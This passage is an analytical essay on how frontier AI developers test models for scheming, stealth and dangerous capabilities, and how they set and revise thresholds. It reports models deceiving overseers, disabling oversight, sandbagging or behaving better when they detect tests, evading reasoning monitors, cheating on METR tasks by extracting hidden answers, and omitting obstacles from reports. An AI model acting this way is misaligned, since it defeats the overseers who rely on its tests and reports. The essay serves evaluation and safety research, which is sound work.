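In 2025 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used such tasks to build a safety case. They argued that a model used inside a company could cause severe harm by sabotaging the company's code, research or decisions. They thought it would need both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans to do this. A model that lacks either ability should not pose this danger, and they concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was such a model.

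Google DeepMind has since tested newer models on these tasks. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro, given 50 attempts, solved 3 of the 11 situational awareness tasks and 1 of the 4 stealth tasks. (The company lists five stealth tasks in one place and four in another.) Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports similar stealth results for the next model, but a success rate of almost 100% on three awareness tasks, including Max Tokens, that no earlier model had solved consistently. The model's results on other tasks were uneven, so the company judged it still below the alert threshold. Both results predate the Gemini 4 models.

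With 50 attempts, the result depends heavily on the rule for passing. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once 92% of the time. In its hacking tests, Google DeepMind counts a challenge as solved after one success, but here it treated inconsistent success as reassuring. That is reasonable if the developer would notice a failed attempt and withdraw the model, but too lenient if thousands of copies are at work and a failed attempt looks like an ordinary software bug.

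### Does severe harm require expert stealth?

The safety case also depends on the claim that only a highly skilled deceiver could cause severe harm. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) challenged this claim in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, using two accidents that involved no deception. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Ordinary checks did not prevent the damage in either case.

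CrowdStrike is the better example. Barrett and colleagues count harm as severe if it involves more than $1 billion in losses or at least 100 deaths, and Knight Capital lost less than half that sum. Accidents don't show how often a deliberate attempt would succeed, but they do show that a model willing to be discovered afterwards would only need to hide its intentions until one change took effect. The stealth tasks should therefore include short acts of sabotage as well as long deceptions.

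Barrett and colleagues also found that the safety case left important terms undefined. It doesn't define severe harm, and it covers "internal deployment" without making clear whether this means a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Chrome and Android. The safety case could also expire quickly, because situational awareness makes a model more useful and developers are trying to improve it.

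Google DeepMind changed the role of these tests in April 2026. In November 2025 it had described an exploratory critical capability level: the level of stealth and awareness at which it could no longer rule out a model "significantly undermining human control". Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the definition but makes it a *tracked* level, a category for significant rather than severe harm. A model that reaches it no longer needs the full safety case that a critical level requires. It gets periodic risk assessments, and the company adds protections, such as monitoring the model's reasoning, if it considers the remaining risk unacceptable.

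The company can also accept the risk if it thinks the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. That decision depends much more on propensity tests, evidence that Balesni and colleagues thought too weak to rely on in 2024.

### Testing what models choose to do

In the best-known early experiments of this kind, Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research gave models a goal in 2024 and placed them in staged workplaces where they could discover that their overseers wanted something else. Several leading models of the time deceived their overseers or tried to disable oversight in at least some runs. Those models are long out of date, but the experiments showed that models could come up with scheming as a strategy without being told how.

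Newer tests cover many more situations. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes Gram, a system in which one model invents realistic jobs and simulates their surroundings while a Gemini model does the work. Gemini models misbehaved in 2–3% of the scenarios, and in up to 8% when the model running the test tried to provoke misbehavior. Gemini 3 models also produced notably more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 2.5 models.

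A rate like 2–3% is an average over whichever situations the testers chose, so it is hard to know what it means outside the test. The same model would have a higher rate if the temptations were stronger. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) suggests a remedy from exam design, where statisticians estimate a person's ability and each question's difficulty together so that results from different exams are comparable. The paper extends this mathematics to propensities. It found that among models with similar abilities, differences in propensity predicted differences in performance. The four traits it tested, which include risk aversion and introversion, are much simpler than scheming, so it is still unknown whether the method would work for scheming.

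Rare misbehaviour is an even harder problem. Balesni and colleagues describe a model that takes only 1 in 10,000 of its opportunities to pursue a hidden goal. Evaluators who gave it 1,000 honeypots would have about a 10% chance of seeing it misbehave, and they would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. In wide use, the same model might have a million real opportunities and take about 100 of them.

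### How does recognising a test distort the result?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In work with OpenAI in 2025, Apollo Research saw it rise from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run.

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in two main ways. Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models transcripts from both tests and real use and asked them to tell which were which. The answers are easy to score because the researchers know where each transcript came from, but a model that can spot a test when asked might not think about it otherwise. Researchers can also read a model's reasoning during a test and count how often it mentions being tested. This captures spontaneous suspicion but misses any that the model doesn't write down. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples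 at high reasoning effort. That figure shouldn't be read as a rise from 20.6%, since the models and probably the tests were different.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort a result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it believes are real and never in those it recognises as tests. If the share of tests it recognises rises from 2% to 20.6%, its measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 4.9% to 4.0%. If it recognised 90% of tests, the developer would measure a rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate, although the model would be just as dangerous in real use.

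More realistic tests solve only part of the problem. A model may believe that an opportunity is real but decide that it is too likely to get caught, or it may deliberately misbehave only rarely. Balesni and colleagues therefore think that developers also have to monitor the model for signs that it is only pretending to behave well. This is possible as long as the model reasons visibly. If it can disguise or hide its planning, researchers would have to detect the pretence in its internal activity, and Balesni and colleagues considered the methods for doing that immature.

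Capability tests have the same weakness. On OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra at the High level and slightly better at the Critical level, while Sequitur Research, an outside tester, found large improvements. thezvi thinks the best explanation is that the model detected that it was being tested and made less effort. The results could also differ because the organisations used different tests, and a model can improve at one kind of work while getting slightly worse at another. To check thezvi's explanation, OpenAI could train a copy of the model on good answers to its own tests and see whether the score jumps.

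### Are the models only playing a part?

Critics can object that these tests are contrived. A model given a goal and a convenient chance to cheat may infer that the evaluators want it to cheat, so a bad result would show only that it follows instructions or role-plays.

*Models may behave worse when eval aware* reports that Gemini sometimes misbehaves more when it notices that the situation is artificial. Its reasoning often describes the task as a capture-the-flag puzzle, in which the aim is to win by unconventional means, or as a simulation with no consequences. Evaluation awareness can therefore raise the measured rate of misbehaviour as well as lower it, so evaluators can't assume that the true rate is always higher than the measured one. The tests with Gram found both effects, although awareness usually made Gemini behave more safely.

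The objection is strongest against questionnaires. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) compares two versions of the same situation. In a questionnaire, the model reads that the company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then answers whether it would. An agent at work would see a fire-safety policy, chat messages about lunch and a cheerful email about tomorrow's update to a new version of the model. It would have to work out on its own what the email meant for it and how to respond. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the questionnaire answer is poor evidence of how the agent would behave, though they call their own evidence preliminary. Apollo's experiments and Gram avoid part of this problem because the models act instead of describing what they would do.

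The objection that a model may only be playing a part matters little for capability tests. Evaluators want the model to follow the instruction to be stealthy, and if it succeeds, it has the skill even if it was role-playing.

For propensity tests, one reply is that a model can do real damage while role-playing, as may have happened in the cyber-test incidents of July 2026. A developer has to prevent such behaviour whatever the reason, but the reason matters for predicting what the model will do next. A model that treats its surroundings as a game may behave well once it has clear instructions and real work, while one with a hidden goal might behave worse as it gains more access. Evaluators usually can't tell from a staged test which kind of model they have.

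Developers can reduce the problem by testing models on ordinary work. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. Astra triggered about half as many warnings of serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. It never tried to get around an automatic reviewer, while Sol tried to in 5% of cases. The simulation is better evidence about everyday behaviour than a staged temptation, and it gives a model less reason to suspect a test. But ordinary tasks contain few opportunities for serious sabotage, so the simulation is less informative about how a model would respond to one, and evaluators need both kinds of test.

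### What did Anthropic and OpenAI claim in 2026?

By 2026 companies argued that their best models weren't good enough at scheming, or were unlikely to try it. They rarely argued that the models couldn't scheme at all.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 combines evidence about propensity and ability. It argues that the company's alignment assessment found no dangerous, coherent goals, and that the model wasn't able to undermine that assessment. The finding about propensity depends on the finding about ability, so if a later model could fool the assessment, Anthropic could no longer rely on either.

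The company published a broader Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* quotes what it considers the report's most important claim, that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". This is much weaker than claiming that models can't scheme. The commentary divides the risk into several types of misalignment, each with its own chain of probabilities. It rates one factor as high because people have already observed such misalignment, so the low overall risk must come from the other factors.

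The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low in February to low in August. Anthropic also disclosed an internal system, Model 2, that it has no plans to release.

Evidence from a later model makes the claim about covert capabilities harder to defend. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, carried out a secret harmful task 49% of the time in the Anthropic test described near the beginning. One staged test doesn't prove strong covert ability in general, but a model that succeeds in about half its attempts is far from incapable. Anthropic would need to explain why this result doesn't carry over to real work, or rely more on its safeguards.

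Outsiders can check only part of such reasoning. Anthropic gave METR and an internal review team all the text it removed from the public version of its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025). thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the August report a moderately positive sign, but only assuming that Anthropic didn't silently leave out the worst.

OpenAI's position is harder to assess because its newest models recognise tests more often. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra already listed evaluation awareness among the limits on what its alignment tests could show. In the GPT-6.2 card, as thezvi quotes it, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The two models had similar results on most alignment evaluations, though the newer one was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. thezvi concludes that, without a change of course,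 future versions will always be aware of tests. The published figures don't establish that, but similar scores are weaker evidence of good behaviour when the model shows more awareness of being tested.

OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. Forkast reports that monitoring actions alone worked better for Astra than for Sol, so OpenAI can still catch misbehaviour visible in the model's actions. Monitoring actions is less useful for detecting a model that behaves well only because it suspects a test, because such a model acts like a trustworthy one.

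This matters more now that the models do more of the research. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement. One danger OpenAI describes is that a model could alter evaluation code or results through contributions that look like ordinary work and cause no immediate harm. If human reviewers missed these changes, the company could then judge its next model with tests that the previous model had corrupted.

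## What does a score show, and which result should trigger action?

After testing, a developer has to decide whether the scores call for action. In 2025, companies often published their scores and decisions but not the reasoning that connected them.

### Scores without reasons

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman mainly objected that companies rarely explained why their results indicated safety or what result would have changed their minds. Weak elicitation was a secondary complaint.

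OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for its model o3. It described the first as nearly saturated, and o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats, just below its High threshold. It is hard to see what score on these tests would have crossed that threshold if beating experts did not.

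Google DeepMind said Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help people through the key bottlenecks in making a weapon. The company mentioned open-ended testing by experts but published results only from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Readers couldn't tell whether it thought the model was weaker than an expert, or that a model could beat experts and still be safe.

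Anthropic published thresholds for many of its tests, but mostly didn't say what they meant or which tests its conclusion depended on. It judged that Claude Opus 4 might be dangerous and that Claude Sonnet 4 was not, and repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet was less capable. But being less capable than Opus doesn't show that Sonnet was safe. When Anthropic tested an earlier model, it called its version of LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. Yet for the Claude 4 models, it simply reported scores below the threshold on the same benchmark.

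The cyber results had similar gaps. OpenAI said its models couldn't "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking puzzles, although its Deep Research system solved 70% of them. Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, two of which Sonnet 3.7 had already passed.

One reader defended the high thresholds by arguing that the tests don't require long-term memory or learning on the job, so a model can outscore experts and still be of little practical use. The laboratory trial with 153 novices later gave this view some support, since most participants failed even though they could use o3. OpenAI's conclusion about o3 may therefore have been right. But OpenAI didn't have the trial's results at the time, and its report gave readers no way to tell whether the conclusion was well founded.

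### What the 2026 reports explain

Anthropic now says what at least one of its test scores would mean. It treats 85% on CoBench, its set of solved engineering problems, as the mark for a model that could replace its research staff. According to thezvi, Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, Claude Mythos Preview 54.8% and the internal Model 2 62.8%. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably, which makes 85% harder to reach than it would be on the full set and probably lowers Mythos Preview's score more than the other models' scores.

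OpenAI gave detailed reasons for rating GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity and GPT-5.6 Sol as below that level. It has been less clear about biology, where it has not set a score that would cause concern on its new test of laboratory automation. Its reports also vary in detail. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi called that model's card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's recent ones.

Anthropic still relies heavily on comparisons between models. In its card for Claude Opus 4.8, it concludes that the model does not advance beyond its most capable model, and in its card for Claude Opus 5, it makes a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5. The comparison with Fable 5 is more defensible than the argument about Sonnet 4, because Anthropic had already judged the risk from Fable 5 to be very low, whereas it thought Opus 4 might be dangerous. But if Anthropic was wrong about Fable 5, it is probably wrong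 about Opus 5 too.

Anthropic's cyber scores remain hard to interpret. The July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for known weapons, novel weapons, misaligned systems and automated research, but none for hacking. Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so Stein-Perlman's question about what would change the company's mind often still has no answer.

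Outside review has improved, and it gives readers a second opinion from someone who has seen evidence they can't. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's February Risk Report. It also used evidence from METR's earlier review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages missing from the public version of that report and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. When METR published the updated review in May, it expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly.

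### How much can ten runs show?

Even if a developer explains its threshold, it may have too few runs to tell which side of the threshold a model is on. Suppose evaluators run a model ten times on the practice hospital network, and it never reaches the records server. If its true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of ten failures is

(1 − p)^10

The chance of seeing ten failures in ten attempts falls to 5% when *p*, the model's success rate per attempt, is about 26%. Ten failures are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a model that succeeds in about a quarter of its attempts. A hundred failures in a hundred attempts lower that upper limit to about 3%.

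A few successes leave just as much uncertainty. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is roughly 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate at the lower end would succeed three or more times in ten only 2.5% of the time, and one at the upper end would succeed three or fewer times equally rarely. In UK AISI's tests on a 32-step attack, Mythos Preview first succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, and a later version succeeded in 6 of 10. If both versions had a true rate of 45%, the later one would still beat the earlier one by three or more successes about one time in eight.

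In the hospital test, the evaluators planned to restrict the model's hacking functions if it succeeded in at least 10% of runs. Ten runs cannot show that a model is below that level, because even ten failures are consistent with a success rate as high as 26%. The evaluators would need 29 failures in a row to rule out a rate of 10%, and 299 to rule out 1%.

The problem is worse when attackers can retry. If all 100 test runs fail, the true success rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who also made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

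These calculations assume that the runs are independent examples of what an attacker would face. If the evaluators instead run the model ten times on each of ten networks, a missing skill may cause it to fail all ten runs on the same network. The 100 runs may be little more useful than ten independent runs for predicting how the model would do on a new network, with a limit closer to 26% than to 3%. Testing more networks would help more than adding runs on the same ones.

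### One set of runs, three results

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a success. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks at a higher detected rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

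METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 by METR's standard method. If cheating counted as success, the model could do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

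Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates the model's ability. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Successful cheating could be informative if the worry is that a model will break through technical restrictions, but it is poor evidence that the model can do long research projects. Leaving out the runs with cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most for the estimate.

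Repeating those runs without the loopholes would probably give a result between 11.3 and 270 hours. A developer that had promised to act at 40 hours would be below its threshold under the first rule and above it under the other two, so it would have to choose the rule before seeing the results.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. The conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on METR's judgment and partly on evidence from the model's developer.

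### Fixed scores, judgment and precaution

A developer can act when a model reaches a fixed score, when experts think the evidence as a whole indicates danger, or when the developer can't rule danger out. These rules can lead to different decisions from the same results.

Suppose the model reaches the hospital's records server in 1 of 20 runs, a 5% success rate. A fixed threshold of 10% would let the developer release the hacking functions. A precautionary rule would not, because the true rate could be as high as about 22%. Experts would read the transcripts before deciding. They might restrict the functions if the model often stopped one small step short of the server, since the gang could supply that step, or release them if the one success depended on a password the evaluators had left in the files by mistake.

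A fixed score works best when the test closely resembles the harm and the evaluators have enough runs. Outsiders can check the decision, and the company can't excuse an inconvenient result by changing its interpretation. But the score is unreliable if the test is poor. In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance because they could miss new dangers or trigger too early, and because its most accurate tests kept changing. A company can also choose a threshold so high that it means little. Stein-Perlman called two of Anthropic's 2025 biology thresholds "absurd".

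Expert judgment is most useful when many imperfect tests measure different parts of a danger, or when important evidence comes from outside the tests. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from very low to low. Its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cyber evaluations. Those incidents would not have counted toward a fixed threshold on an alignment test.

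The weakness is that outsiders can't tell what would produce a different judgment. thezvi notes that very low, low and medium risk seem to have no strict definitions. Anthropic even thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of very low.

Quantifying the judgment helps only a little. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated a 1% to 10% chance that a given group would try to develop a novel weapon much worse than COVID-19, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone would then use the weapon or accidentally release it. Multiplying these gives a risk per group of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500. Capability tests mainly inform the second estimate, so even a perfect test would leave the overall risk uncertain by a factor of 40.

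Precaution works best when the possible harm is severe and the response imposes little burden and is easy to reverse. Anthropic took precautions when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter weapons safeguards, and again with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic (2026) judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that such judgments were becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model instead of relying on that judgment alone.

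A rule that treats a model as dangerous unless tests rule out danger stops working when the tests become too easy. The developer then can't rule out danger for any strong model, so the rule no longer distinguishes between them. This was already a problem by August 2026, when Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A company that had promised to halt development whenever it couldn't rule out danger would have to stop indefinitely or accept weaker evidence of safety. A company can follow such a rule more easily when it requires only filters and extra reports, which can be added without stopping work.

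A developer could reduce these problems by treating the fixed score as a minimum and letting experts override it only in the direction of more caution. The developer then couldn't argue away a high score but could still respond to a danger that the test missed. However, it could correct a false alarm only by changing the threshold.

### When a threshold moves

Anthropic has changed its thresholds several times. Its August 2026 Risk Report used more detailed definitions than the February report, and the policy's change log gives the company's reasons for these and earlier revisions.

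| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The ability to copy itself and operate independently prompts more testing, but no longer automatically triggers stricter safeguards | The level it first chose did not justify those safeguards |
| April 2026 | "Doubling the rate of progress" refers to AI capabilities overall, not researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording unclear |
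| May 2026 | The novel-weapons threshold is about replacing scarce specialists | The new wording better matches the threat |
| July 2026 | Faster research doesn't count if overall AI progress is steady or slowing | Progress might then continue at the same rate instead of accelerating |

The April change could decide whether a model crosses the threshold. In August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In November, METR estimated that AI had sped up research at the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If the threshold concerned researchers' productivity, Anthropic would be close to it or past it. Doubling overall progress is a higher bar, because doubling what researchers put in doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. In the policy's example,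 if a year of normal progress equals a ninefold increase in training scale, a year at double the rate equals an 81-fold increase.

The July change makes the threshold even harder to cross. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its former pace, but AI tools kept it steady. The tools would have doubled the rate of progress, yet the model would not cross the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a steady trend is not evidence of that. But thezvi reports that Anthropic also describes the threshold as an early warning of far more extreme acceleration. A threshold that is crossed only when overall progress has visibly sped up, or is about to, gives less warning than one based on how much work AI is already doing.

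The May change made the novel-weapons threshold more precise. Anthropic now describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and asks whether the model could replace an expert whose skills perhaps only hundreds of people in the world have. The baseline is what the team could do using only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the date stops the standard from rising as each new model makes the next seem less remarkable.

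But thezvi worries that the new definition leaves out other ways a model could help. The timing also invites suspicion, because the change took effect on 26 May, shortly before Anthropic published its June verdict that Claude Mythos 5 fell below the threshold. The company had probably seen some of the model's results by then. A related threshold from March 2025 had covered substantial help to "moderately resourced state programs". Mythos 5 would have been harder to place below the threshold under that wording, since Anthropic also said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

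thezvi argues that companies should honour a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because they will find it easy to rationalise an exception when they are in a hurry to release a model. The commentator accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, since otherwise they would never write strict ones. But the standard for doing so should be much higher, especially when a decision is pending, and companies should be willing to bear some cost from a rule they have come to regard as mistaken.

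*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, gives the main argument on the other side, that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it wouldn't follow. GovAI was discussing Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of the whole policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi said the rewrite had broken promises that many people relied on. GovAI also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

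Both arguments have merit, but a company could answer much of the objection by publishing its verdict on a model under both the old and new wording whenever it changes a threshold. Outsiders could then see which models, if any, had benefited from the change and judge whether the company's reasons for it were good enough.

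## What must an evaluation plan state in advance?

When a company changes a threshold or a scoring rule after testing, outsiders can't tell whether it had a good reason or just disliked the result. Other sciences deal with this through *preregistration*, which means writing down the methods and analysis plan before collecting data. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose the same for AI tests. They compare AI developers to drug companies, which often hid evidence that a drug had side effects or didn't work. Most countries now require drug companies to get a trial's methods and analysis plan approved beforehand.

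The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls preregistration best practice. By its definition, evaluators write, review and approve the experiments and a draft report before they start setting up the model.

### What goes wrong when a part is missing?

A plan begins by stating the decision that the test will inform and the threat model behind it. Without these, a company can use the result for a purpose it doesn't suit. For example, the company might cite a test of what amateurs could do as evidence that it needn't protect the model's files from a foreign state.

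The plan must also list the tasks and estimate how hard each one is. A developer that has promised only to "test hacking" can leave out the tasks its model passed, or choose tasks so hard that any model would fail and then present the failures as reassuring.

The plan must also state the exact model version, which safeguards are switched on, and the test dates. A result for one version may not hold for the next, as UK AISI found with Claude Mythos Preview. The dates let readers judge whether better tools have appeared since.

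The plan must state the elicitation budget, which covers tools, tokens, attempts and staff time. Otherwise, evaluators can stop as soon as the score is comfortably low, and readers can't tell whether the model lacks the capability or the evaluators didn't try hard enough to elicit it.

Evaluators need to settle who takes the test for the human baseline, with what tools, for how long and for what reward. Otherwise a company can call its model "below expert level" after picking whichever experts beat it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn of the opposite error, in which people who aren't trying hard set the baseline too low and make the model look more dangerous than it is.

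Leaving the number of runs open is especially risky because evaluators could run several batches and report only one with no successes. If a model succeeds in 10% of runs, a batch of ten runs has about a 35% chance of containing no successes. Evaluators who run four batches have an 82% chance of getting at least one such batch. The scoring rule matters just as much, as METR found when it had to decide how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

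Gekker and colleagues say the threshold must be fairly easy to measure and correspond closely to the threat, and experts must be able to agree on whether a result crosses it. They would much rather have experts argue about the threshold while designing the test than while judging the result. The plan should also set the safety buffer in advance, because a company under pressure to release can easily persuade itself that a smaller margin is enough.

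Containment also affects the measurement. If evaluators discover halfway through that agents can reach real systems, as happened in July 2026, they have to cut the connection, which makes the runs before and after the cut different tests.

The plan should name the people who run the test and the people who check it. If only staff with a stake in the release read the transcripts, nobody else will notice if they interpret them generously. The plan should also commit the company to publishing the results, which prevents it from reporting only the reassuring tests.

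Finally, the company must decide what to do if the tests saturate or if it can't finish them in time. Without a rule, it will tend to keep to its release date anyway, as OpenAI did when it released o1-preview before its laboratory test was ready. The schedule should also leave time to consider the results. McCaslin and colleagues note that some developers have had only hours or days between getting results and releasing a model.

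### A one-line announcement and a full plan

The table shows what a plan for the hospital attack might contain, instead of a general statement such as "We will test our next model for cyber risk." All its numbers and dates are invented.

| Part | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Decision and threat model | Whether all paying customers get the hacking functions or only vetted ones. The attackers are four people without security training who have one stolen password and two weeks. Theft of the model's files is a separate question. |
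| Tasks | Fetch a marked file from the records server on each of 60 practice hospital networks with different layouts, software and flaws. A professional would need an estimated 8 to 40 hours for each. |
| Model and dates | A helpful-only copy of the version due for release, tested from 1 to 19 March 2027. The company decides no earlier than 2 April. The result expires after six months, or sooner if the company trains the model further. |
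| Elicitation | Six engineer-weeks on 15 other networks. The team tries two scaffolds there and uses the better one in the test, with 100 million tokens per run. If 200 million tokens let the model solve more of the 15, the test uses the higher limit. |
| Human baseline | Eight professional testers attack three networks each, with the same tools and up to five days per network. They earn a bonus for each success. |
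| Runs and scoring | One run per network. The model succeeds if it delivers the file before the security software raises an alarm. The team repeats runs that crash. If the model cheats, the team closes the loophole and repeats the run, or counts a success if it can't. |
| Threshold and buffer | The company considers a 10% success rate dangerous. It wants to rule out 5%, in case better tools double the rate. After even one success, only vetted customers get the functions. |
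| Containment | No internet connection, but local copies of common tools and web pages. A person watches and can stop any run. If the model acts outside the practice network, testing stops until an outside reviewer agrees to restart it. |
| People | The company's test team runs the model. An outside laboratory reads the transcripts of all successes and 20 failures, and can order repeats. |
| Publication | The plan, without details of the networks, before testing. All results within 30 days of the last run. |
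| Saturation or delay | If the model succeeds on 48 or more networks, the company replaces them with harder ones that have live defenders. If the team hasn't completed 60 valid runs by 2 April, only vetted customers get the functions. |

The company chose 60 networks because a model with a true success rate of 5% would fail on all of them only 4.6% of the time (0.95^60). Sixty failures would be good evidence that the rate is below 5%, provided the networks are a fair sample of what the gang would face. Each network gets only one run because a failed attempt on a real network could alert the defenders.

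This is a strict rule. A model with a true success rate of 1% would succeed at least once, and so lose its general release, 45% of the time. If the company built 93 networks, it could allow one success and still rule out a true success rate of 5% with the same confidence. The chance of restricting the 1% model would fall to 24%. The company has to choose between building more networks and accepting more false alarms before it knows which would suit its model.

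### How two evaluators could disagree

Two evaluators could both keep the promise in the company's one-line announcement and reach opposite conclusions. One might test the public version of the model, which refuses some of the work, on 10 networks with 2.5 million tokens per run. The model never succeeds, and the evaluator reports no sign of serious cyber risk. The other might test the helpful-only version on all 60 networks with 100 million tokens per run. That version succeeds on three, and the evaluator reports that criminals could use it to get into hospital records.

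They could disagree even about the second set of results. The first evaluator points out that the model failed on 95% of the networks, while the professional testers succeeded in 14 of their 24 attempts. The second replies that a gang attacking 20 hospitals could expect to get into one, and that with so few successes the true success rate could be as high as 12%. The announcement doesn't specify which comparison counts.

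Under the plan, both evaluators have to use the helpful-only version, the same networks and the same token limit. If they get three successes, both have to conclude that only vetted customers should have the hacking functions. The first evaluator may still think the rule is too strict or the practice networks are easier than real ones. Those objections are reasonable, and the company can use them to improve its next plan, but they don't change this verdict.

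### What do existing standards require?

The European Union's Code of Practice does the most to commit developers before they test. It describes how developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act, including the duty to evaluate those models. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will assume a developer that follows the Code complies with the Act, which is a strong reason to sign.

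The Code's Safety and Security chapter singles out four kinds of risk, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must write scenarios for the risks they identify. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), they must often use "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

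An appendix sets rules for the evaluations themselves. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), elicitation must minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. It must also match the abilities of likely misusers and the way the developer expects people to use the model. The International Network adds that results must be reproducible and valid, both within the test and as evidence about real conditions.

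According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators unless they show that their model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or they can't find a qualified evaluator. The first exemption has the same weakness as other comparisons between models.

According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the Code also requires developers to set risk tiers and acceptance criteria in advance, then compare each risk with them just before release. Developers must also quantify a safety margin that allows for gaps in their evaluations. Setting the criteria in advance would prevent a company from inventing its standard after seeing the scores. But developers still choose the tasks, the number of runs and the token limit. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left out numerical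 performance indicators and tightened the reporting commitments instead. Two signatories could therefore test similar models with limits of 10 million and 100 million tokens, and both claim to use the state of the art.

STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, applies only to the report and has 28 criteria, each worth a full point, half a point or nothing. A report gets full credit on elicitation only if it describes the methods in detail, including limits on tokens or time. The report also has to explain which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability and whether the evaluators chose those scores before or after the test.

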